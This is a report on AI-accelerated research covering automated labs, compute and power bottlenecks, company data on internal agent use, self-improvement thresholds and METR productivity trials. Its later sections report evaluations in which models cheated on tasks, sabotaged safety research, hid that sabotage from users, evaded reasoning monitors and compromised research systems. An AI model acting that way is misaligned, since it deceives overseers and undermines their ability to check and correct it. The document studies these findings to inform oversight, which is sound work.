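A self-driving laboratory connects planning software to robots and instruments. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) describes a four-step cycle. Software translates a goal into laboratory operations, robots carry them out, instruments record the results, and a program uses the results to decide what to do next. An ordinary laboratory robot, by contrast, repeats a fixed procedure regardless of the results.

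To choose the next experiment, the program keeps a probability for each possible explanation of the results so far. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the choice as picking the experiment with the highest value of

score = expected usefulness + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk

where η, λ and κ set how much each term counts. Suppose that, with these weights included, repeating the best known recipe scores 5 for usefulness, nothing for information and −1 for cost, a total of 4. An untried recipe might score 3 for usefulness, 3 for information and −1 for cost. Its total is 5, so the program tries it. Measurements are noisy, so one result rarely settles a question. If a test is right 80% of the time and the program starts at even odds, one positive result raises the probability to 80% and a second raises it to 94%.

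In 2020, Benjamin Burger, Andrew Cooper and colleagues at the University of Liverpool used a search of this kind to direct a wheeled robot. In eight days the robot ran 688 experiments on mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water, varying ingredients that people had chosen. It found a mixture six times as active as those it started with.

Language models make such laboratories easier to set up, because they can read instrument manuals and write the control code. In 2023, a GPT-4 system called Coscientist planned and ran chemical reactions this way. Mistakes become more serious, however. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or put people in danger.

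### A-Lab's disputed materials

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2023. They gave it 58 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Models trained on published recipes proposed which powders to mix and how hot to bake them. Robots mixed and baked the powders, an X-ray instrument scanned the product, and another model used the scan to identify what the product contained. If less than half of the product was the target compound, a search algorithm suggested a different recipe.

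The team reported that A-Lab made 41 of the 58 compounds in 17 days. It made 35 of these using recipes based on the literature, and only six by learning from its own experiments.

The chemists Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reviewed A-Lab's X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, the automated analysis often fitted the X-ray patterns badly. The predictions also assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but elements often share positions at random, and many of the products were probably known disordered compounds.

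Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots ran for 17 days and made powders, but the evaluator was the weak part. A faster laboratory with the same evaluator would only have produced doubtful discoveries more quickly.

### Robin and Kosmos

FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, began by automating the planning and analysis of experiments, while people did the laboratory work. It used its Robin system, announced in May 2025, to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin's agents read the literature, proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and listed drugs that might have this effect. Researchers tested the drugs on cells and returned the data. Robin analysed the data, proposed a follow-up experiment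 on gene activity, and suggested more drugs.

The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months from idea to paper. Researchers had already studied related drugs for other eye diseases, so this was a modest extension of existing work. The evidence comes from cells in a dish, and testing whether the drug helps patients would take years of clinical trials.

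Kosmos, released in November 2025 by FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific, analyses data and reads papers but does no physical experiments. A person gives it a dataset and a goal, and its agents work for up to 12 hours, adding their findings to a shared record. Scientists who checked statements from its reports found that 79% were accurate. Accuracy was about 86% for statements that came directly from data analysis, but only 58% for those that combined findings into an interpretation. Interpreting results is part of research judgment, a skill that agents lacked in the tests on AI research. Collaborators estimated that one run did about six months of their own work, not counting the experiments needed to confirm the results.

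### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

A much larger experiment connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. The method uses DNA, salts, energy sources and lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria).

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a lab where GPT-5 designed experiments to make protein more cheaply and robots ran them. Each plate held 78 different mixtures in four copies each, and a program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly a fluorescent protein glowed, which indicates how much of it each mixture had made. GPT-5 then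 analysed the results and designed the next batch. In six rounds over six months, the lab tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, only two of which had fundamental design flaws. The cost per gram of protein fell to $422, compared with $698 for the best published recipe.

Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote every robot protocol. In the first round, results from identical mixtures varied by more than 40% until staff changed the stock solutions to make dispensing more accurate. After the third round, staff improved the lysate, switched to a different DNA design, and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software, more detailed data and the paper describing the $698 recipe. Results then improved sharply, but because all of these changes came together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5's reasoning.

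The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the saving. Lysate and DNA account for more than 90% of the $698 recipe's cost. Ginkgo's standard procedure used less of both, in the same amounts for every mixture, so GPT-5 didn't choose them.

| Change | Cost per gram afterwards | Where the change came from |
|---|---|---|
| None | $698 | Best published recipe |
| Less lysate and DNA | About $562 | Ginkgo's standard procedure |
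| More protein per litre | About $443 | GPT-5's mixtures, helped by better lysate and DNA |
| Cheaper other ingredients | $422 | GPT-5's mixtures |

Applying the changes in a different order would alter the split a little. GPT-5's mixtures may also have contributed to the first saving, if they kept the yield up with less lysate and DNA. Even so, about half of the saving came from amounts people had set.

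The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled by hand. The same mixture made only about a tenth as much protein per litre in the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the liquid. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the result covers one protein and one production system. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, it made enough of six to be visible in a standard laboratory test.

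Robots in 2026 still cope badly with surprises. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the term "dark laboratories" for laboratories meant to keep running and handle faults without people, and finds that recovery from faults is still immature. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* mentions LabVLA, which uses a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. LabVLA's developers say they have not yet shown it changing a protocol in response to its measurements.

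### How much time instant thinking would save

Suppose one research cycle takes 2 days of planning, 12 of experiment and 2 of analysis. An AI that plans and analyses instantly cuts the cycle from 16 days to 12. The laboratory then completes about 30 cycles a year instead of 23, a gain of a third. By Amdahl's law, a more intelligent AI would not shorten the cycle further, because only the experiment still takes time.

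One response is to run many experiments in parallel. At 20 hours each, Ginkgo's 29,527 mixtures would have taken 67 years one at a time. Parallel experiments produce more information per round, but they don't help when one experiment depends on the result of another. Ten 12-day experiments in sequence take 120 days, however many robots are available.

The 12 days may also include delays that better organisation could remove. Ginkgo's rounds averaged a month, although the reactions usually needed less than a day. The rest of the time went on tasks such as running large numbers of plates, preparing liquids and improving the procedure. More robots and better software could shorten much of that work, but they could not speed up the reactions.

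Simulation can replace some experiments. It works best where scientists know the underlying rules or have a lot of data, as in predicting protein shapes. Researchers still have to check simulations against reality, and A-Lab's problems came partly from calculations that ignored disorder in crystals.

Choosing experiments better could save the most time. If a project needs 20 cycles, cutting thinking time to zero shortens it from 320 days to 240. If better choices also halve the number of cycles, the project takes 120 days, making it 2.7 times as fast overall. There is little evidence yet that language models can choose this well. In the early rounds at Ginkgo, a second model acting as a senior scientist graded the proposed plates. The best mixtures came from plates with both high and low grades, and costs kept falling in rounds without grading. Smith and colleagues did not design this as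 a controlled test, so it only suggests that the grades were of little use.

### What scientists report

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (September 2026) from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They found that respondents saved an average of nearly seven hours a week by using AI and put most of that time back into research. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. While 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, about a quarter said it had shrunk.

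Checking AI output also uses up some of the time saved. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The effort depends on the field. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make and test a protein to check a prediction about it.

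*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that only a minority of the scientists surveyed named physical experiments or data collection as the bottleneck, nearly a quarter overall and about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. A longer backlog of ideas could be a good sign if the new ideas are better than the old ones, but the survey didn't measure their quality. About half of the respondents said AI had pushed them towards safer projects. The answers are the scientists' own estimates, and recruitment through online panels may have attracted frequent AI users.

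Records of actual use also show people checking AI's work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. On average, the academics followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to ask for a check or a revision. They did so more often when the request needed more expertise.

Codreanu expects AI to speed up discovery most in fields that can test ideas entirely on a computer. AI research is one of these fields, so the survey gives little reason to doubt that software research could accelerate. It does suggest that faster AI research would not immediately speed up medicine or materials research equally. Automated laboratories could narrow the gap, but Stanford's James Zou told Hall that they are expensive and mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry. Animal experiments are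 much harder to automate.

### Chip factories and power lines

Making more chips takes longer than improving software because new chip factories (fabs) take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. A fab also needs machines that print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, and it delivers a few dozen a year. Even in a working fab, a wafer of advanced chips takes several months to go through more than a thousand processing steps.

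A finished AI chip also needs fast memory, which comes from three main suppliers, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processors into one unit. The scarcest part limits output, so a company that can get processors for 120 units, packaging for 100 and memory for 80 can make only 80 units. Better AI chip design gets more work out of each unit but doesn't produce more memory. The November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, lists shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment among the limits on growth.

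The IEA expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double the current level, assuming governments follow their stated policies (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Doubling in five years means growth of about 15% a year, while the stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because data centres also run ordinary software and newer chips do more work per unit of electricity. But the gap is so large that the chip stock probably can't keep growing at that pace without far more power than the IEA expects.

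Companies plan to build more than the grids can handle. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts. Britain's peak demand is about the same. At full power all year, the sites would use 438 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as the whole increase the IEA expects. *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a news item on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, adds that in some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than those markets' current peak demand.

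Connecting a data centre to the grid takes longer than building it. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that a data centre can be running in two to three years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. A company with enough money and urgency can shorten some of these delays. In 2024, xAI set up its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days by using an existing factory building and gas turbines on the site. Other companies may not be able to do the same, because turbines are also scarce, and xAI still needed chips that fabs had already made.

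AI would keep getting cheaper to run even if new hardware were limited. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would reduce the cost of a fixed amount of AI work at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The calculation assumes that past rates of improvement continue. It also covers only work that AI can already do, and new abilities might need far more compute.

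### Robots that build robots

All of these delays involve physical labour, such as building fabs, laying cables and assembling transformers. If robots could do this work and build more robots, the workforce would no longer depend on the number of people. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought expect this to happen in stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that if AI did all the thinking, robot factories using existing physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. Much later, tiny machines might do so in days or weeks.

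A population that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, so 1,000 robots would become a million. This growth would speed up the third of Forethought's feedback loops, the expansion of chip production.

The argument is weak because it requires robots to make nearly everything that goes into a robot. Suppose they can make every part except one chip, and the supply of this chip grows by 20% a year. Once the chips run short, the robot population also grows by 20% a year and takes nearly four years to double. The same problem arose in a 1980 NASA study of a self-copying factory for the Moon. The factory would have started with about 100 tonnes of equipment and copied itself in a year, but 4 to 10% of its parts, including its electronics, would still have come from Earth.

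The closest thing to a working example is Fanuc's factory in Japan, where robots have assembled other robots for more than two decades, at times running for up to a month without staff. This shows that robots can do the final assembly, but the factory still relies on parts and materials from a much larger economy in which people do most of the physical work. People also decide when to expand the factory.

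Robot numbers don't yet show self-expansion either. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number would double in about eight years. Nearly all of these machines repeat fixed movements, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast more capable robots could spread. Some companies hope to speed up this growth. In February 2025, for instance, Apptronik and the manufacturer Jabil announced plans to have humanoid robots work in the factory that makes them and eventually help build more of the same model.

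Chips would probably be the last of their own parts that robots learned to make. ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, buys from about 5,000 suppliers, and its most advanced machines need mirrors polished to within a fraction of a nanometre. Robots would have to take over much of this supply network, or find a simpler way to make chips, before the number of robots could double every year without depending on people.

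## What AI companies report about AI in their own research

Outside tests can't measure how much agents speed up a working laboratory, because staff choose which jobs to give the agents and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published records of how their own researchers use agents. These records cover far more real work than any benchmark, but each company chose what to measure and sells the models its researchers were using.

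### Anthropic's figures

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's main codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts only lines it can trace to Claude, and programs that generate files automatically produce some of the rest, so people write less than the remaining 20%. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

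In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount had been flat for four years until 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026, when agents began to work alone for longer. That timing makes AI the likely cause. But Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The volume of code has also grown elsewhere. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion commits (saved changes) in 2025 and was on course for 14 billion in 2026, though software is probably not improving 14 times as fast.

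In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question excluded projects they took on only because AI made them practical. Anthropic finds the answer plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their own biases.

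An example from April shows why the exclusion matters. Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's work on its main priorities.

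Anthropic also has a Claude model grade Claude Code sessions. A session counts as a success only if the agent clearly completed the task and nobody had to correct it. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

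Part of the rise could reflect changes in the tasks that staff delegate, and a Claude model may grade other Claude models leniently. The tasks are also "open-ended" only in the sense that the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like. Everyone can still tell when the jobs stop crashing. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to decide what would count as an answer, and they failed.

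### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment more directly. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, for example while investigating why a model scored badly on a benchmark. Anthropic gave each Claude model the work up to that point and had it propose a next step. A separate Claude, with access to how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

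The researcher's choice had already turned out badly in every one of these cases, so even a mediocre alternative could win. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The two results together give a rough idea of what would happen if the model made every decision. If a share q of the researcher's decisions are detours, the model wins more than half of all comparisons only when

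0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) > 0.5

which requires q to be above 0.68. Mythos Preview would therefore be the better guide only for a researcher who goes astray about two times in three.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that newer models are better at noticing when an investigation is going wrong. But with 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of about four points, and the judge may prefer suggestions that resemble its own. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a smaller decision than choosing what to investigate, which Anthropic still regards as a human strength.

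### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the target of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September, the company announced that it had met the target. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics, and the company had not published a pass mark beforehand. Under OpenAI's definition, people still choose the problems, so the system needs little research judgment. The fully automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 would need much more.

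Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for nearly 25 hours, or 3.1 eight-hour workdays, for every workday of human labour. This is about the same as one agent running around the clock for each member of staff. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and the people who maintain its infrastructure.

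An agent-workday measures running time, not work done. In eight hours, one agent might finish what would take a person a week, while another repeats a failed approach. The price of the agents' output gives a second measure of usage. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output per day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a tenth of researchers were using more than $7,000. The average must therefore be at least $940, since the top tenth contributes at least $700 and the next four tenths at least $240. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but researchers seem to find the agents useful enough to use a lot of computing power on them.

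OpenAI sorted the agents' output with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Writing code was the largest category in January 2026. By August, all categories had grown, including technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. OpenAI measured the fractions in tokens, the word fragments that models produce. A decision to drop a project takes far fewer tokens than the code for one, so planning would look small even if agents did much of it. OpenAI also says people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

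OpenAI reports that agents succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks of several lengths. But over those months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The definition of a research intern includes longer tasks than these but allows for human direction, so the interventions don't contradict OpenAI's claim. They do mean that the agents often needed supervision within a single day's work. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine, which would make the success rates too high if those tasks failed more often than the rest.

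OpenAI reports that its researchers now post fewer requests in one of its main internal channels for technical help, and it knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the traffic. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. Although nobody designed these as measures of AI's usefulness, they are some of the most persuasive evidence for it, because people have little reason to stop asking for help unless they get good answers elsewhere. Agents have probably removed a source of delay, although OpenAI doesn't report how much time this saves.

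The number of experiments is harder to interpret. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's supply of compute had also grown a lot. That month, OpenAI restricted its strongest model, Astra, for security reasons. Within a week, the computing time for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and OpenAI's figures suggest that staff moved most of the freed chips to other models. A laboratory can therefore run a record number of experiments while work on its best model slows down.

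### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI also has a single score for how well a model does AI research, the RSI (recursive self-improvement) Index. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the model's July launch announcement, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and the older GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. It lists the index below four separate tests.

| Test | What the agent has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
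|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | 50% | 50.8% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3% | 22.4% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | Shorten the training of a small language model | 2.65% | 1.66% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Post-train a small model within five hours | 38.8% | 29.6% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | A combined score | 41.7% | 41.9% | 57.9% |

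OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it combines the tests into the index. The index isn't their plain average, which would be 47.3% for Sol and 30.2% for GPT-5.5. The index also places the small model Luna slightly above GPT-5.5, although Luna did clearly worse on three of the four tests and led by less than a point on the other, debugging. Either debugging has most of the weight, or the index includes results that the table omits. Those results could come from a revised version of MLE-Bench, which OpenAI describes alongside the four tests in its system card for GPT-5.6.

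The separate tests are more useful than the index because their scores have a definite meaning. The NanoGPT score is the share of training time that the agent saves. Sol saved 9.69%, making training about 1.1 times as fast, while the best human solution saved 72.38%, making it 3.6 times as fast. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra saved 14.5%. In PostTrainBench Lite, 0% means the agent did not improve the original model, and 100% means it matched the developers' own post-trained version. Sol closed about half of that gap. OpenAI found that its models often settled on a narrow set of strategies and, at high reasoning effort, sometimes tuned a model so closely to the evaluation that the model's performance suffered.

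The debugging test comes closest to daily research. Its 41 problems originally took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to solve, and in six of them the fault was misbehaviour by a model or a badly designed training environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. This corresponds to 32 problems solved, four more than Sol, though luck could account for part of that difference.

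A rise from 42% to 58% on the index can't be converted into a speed-up, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether research goes 5% or 50% faster with the higher-scoring model. The index also can't yet serve as a public record of progress, because it doesn't appear in the launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Thresholds for AI self-improvement

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each defined levels of AI research ability that require stronger precautions. OpenAI's definitions are from the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's are from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

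| Company | Threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or each new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
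| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024, for example twice as fast |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

OpenAI's High level is based on how much a model helps each researcher, which a company can estimate before release. A threshold based on the pace of progress is closer to what matters for an intelligence explosion, but a company can only confirm that it has crossed one after months of faster progress. It would also have to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than from extra chips and staff.

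GPT-6 Astra was still below High in early September, three days before OpenAI announced its research intern. The two statements are compatible, since an intern can be useful without matching a mid-career engineer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as below High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's description of Astra as the first model at this level that it has deployed externally, so an unreleased model may have reached the level earlier.

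OpenAI rates none of its models Critical. Under its framework, a Critical rating would require the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A High rating mainly requires stronger security and safeguards. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to rate its models low, which makes its High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra more credible than a company's boast about the same ability would be.

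Anthropic judged in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was below its threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Google judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below both of its levels. Neither judgment covers the companies' newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

Outside evaluators can check such ratings only to a limited extent. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement before its release, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. According to R&D World, METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and R&D work and did not reach Critical. METR could not base this conclusion on the time horizon, its usual measure, because Sol cheated so often that the estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. OpenAI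 says METR relied partly on other evaluation results and on incident reports that the company supplied.

### What trials of developers found

The company figures don't measure what would have happened without AI. METR made that comparison in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks on large software projects that they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Beforehand, they had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

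The slowdown is out of date, since the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but the gap between their estimates and the measured result still matters for surveys such as Anthropic's. The programmers thought AI cut their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast. They actually worked 0.84 times as fast as they did without AI, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. Their bias could be larger or smaller, because they used much better models on different work.

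METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Ten programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both estimates of the time saved unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

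METR responded by redesigning the experiment. The difficulty is a sign that the tools had become more useful, but it also means the best method of measuring their effect stops working as people come to depend on them. An AI company could still run such a trial by giving a new model to a random selection of the staff who already use the old one. That would measure how much the new model adds, the quantity required for growth models, without asking anyone to give up AI.

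Faster work on single tasks may not produce more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared several stages of software production and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% (2.8-fold) but software releases by only 30% (1.3-fold). If the same relation held at Anthropic, eight times as much code would mean about 1.7 times as much finished work. This is only an illustration, since the relation may differ in research, but it fits Anthropic's experience that human review became a new bottleneck once agents produced more code than people could read.

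Anthropic has tried to relieve that bottleneck with an automated reviewer, which now reads every proposed change before staff can merge it. The company tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. This could let people review less closely, but the reviewer would have missed the other two thirds, so it can't replace human review yet.

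### From output to progress

When each researcher finishes more work, AI progress doesn't speed up by the same factor, because research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed, how much research effort rises depends on the elasticity of substitution between them.

| Gain in staff output | Research effort if elasticity is 1 | Research effort if elasticity is 0.5 |
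|---|---|---|
| 8 times (Anthropic's code count) | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 times (the staff's median estimate) | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 2.7 times (after a correction like METR's) | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |

Even the doubled effort in the middle row wouldn't double the pace of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent progress to better software and half to growing compute. If software improved twice as fast and compute grew as before, total progress would be 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic similarly estimated in April 2026 that doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity alone would take a far larger gain than the fourfold one its staff reported. On these figures, AI already speeds up AI research noticeably, but by less than the companies' thresholds for acceleration.

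Anthropic argues that the effect will compound even if Claude never develops good research judgment. Like Genewein and colleagues, it attributes most progress to small steps, and it says Claude is good at trying something at a larger scale, finding what breaks and fixing it. Each researcher could then spend nearly all their time choosing directions and supervise much more work.

This argument supports higher productivity better than it supports continued growth in productivity. If choosing directions is 5% of the work and agents do the rest instantly, researchers can become at most 20 times as productive, and then the gains stop. For the acceleration to continue, agents would have to take over some of the choosing or need less compute per result. Anthropic thinks judgment may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, and cites the 64% result as an early sign. Agents' poor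 choices also waste compute, which becomes more expensive to the laboratory as labour gets cheaper.

### Measures that would settle more

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Alan Chan, Ranay Padarath and colleagues argue that benchmark scores may not reflect how much research companies have automated. Benchmarks also can't show whether automation speeds up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety, or whether people can still oversee research as it gets faster. The paper proposes a set of better measures.

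One proposed measure is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than to people. It should rise as AI replaces researchers. Another is how researchers divide their time. If they used to spend 30% of the week on coding and now spend 5%, Amdahl's law gives an estimate of the time saved, and the tasks that fill the rest of the week are the new bottlenecks. A third is the number of incidents in which an AI system subverts the research it is working on or the controls around it. Anthropic's June essay and OpenAI's September post only partly cover these measures.

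| Subject | Published | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of spending | OpenAI's AI use per researcher, at list prices | Total spending on people, AI labour and experiments |
| Researchers' time | OpenAI's breakdown of what agents do | The same breakdown for people |
| Subversion incidents | OpenAI's account of agents compromising its research systems in July | A regular count, and the number of tasks it comes from |
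| Human oversight | How often staff correct or redirect agents | How many errors staff fail to notice |
| Safety compared with capabilities | No comparison | Progress in each, measured the same way |

Much is still unknown about how much compute AI companies use to run AI for their own research. OpenAI announced in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but it could now be anywhere from a small fraction of a percent to nearly 100%. At 1%, agents would take hardly any compute away from experiments, but at 50%, adding more artificial labour would leave less compute for the experiments it depends on.

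Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected and redirected Claude less and less often for a year. The simplest explanation is that Claude makes fewer mistakes, but people also check an agent less when they trust it. A company could test between the two explanations by planting known errors in a sample of agents' work and counting how many its staff catch.

Reliable counts of subversion will also become harder to produce. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research while working as a research agent. It found no confirmed cases when Sol started from scratch. When the institute placed Sol partway through a sabotage attempt, Sol continued about 1% of the time, and in 76% of those cases it did not mention the sabotage in its reports to the user. The institute caught these cases by reading the model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI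 passages quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading that kind of monitoring in some tests, and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. If recorded incidents fall, it could therefore be because models are safer or because their misbehaviour is harder to detect.

OpenAI has said governments should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Such a rule would need common definitions as well as more data. Anthropic counts a session as a failure if a person had to correct the agent, while OpenAI counts a task as a success even if people intervened several times. A higher success rate at one company therefore doesn't mean its agents are better.

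## Forecasts and surveys on timing

Company records measure how much AI helps with research today. To estimate when AI could do the research without people, many forecasters start by extending the trend in METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

### How METR measures a time horizon

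METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of any length. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

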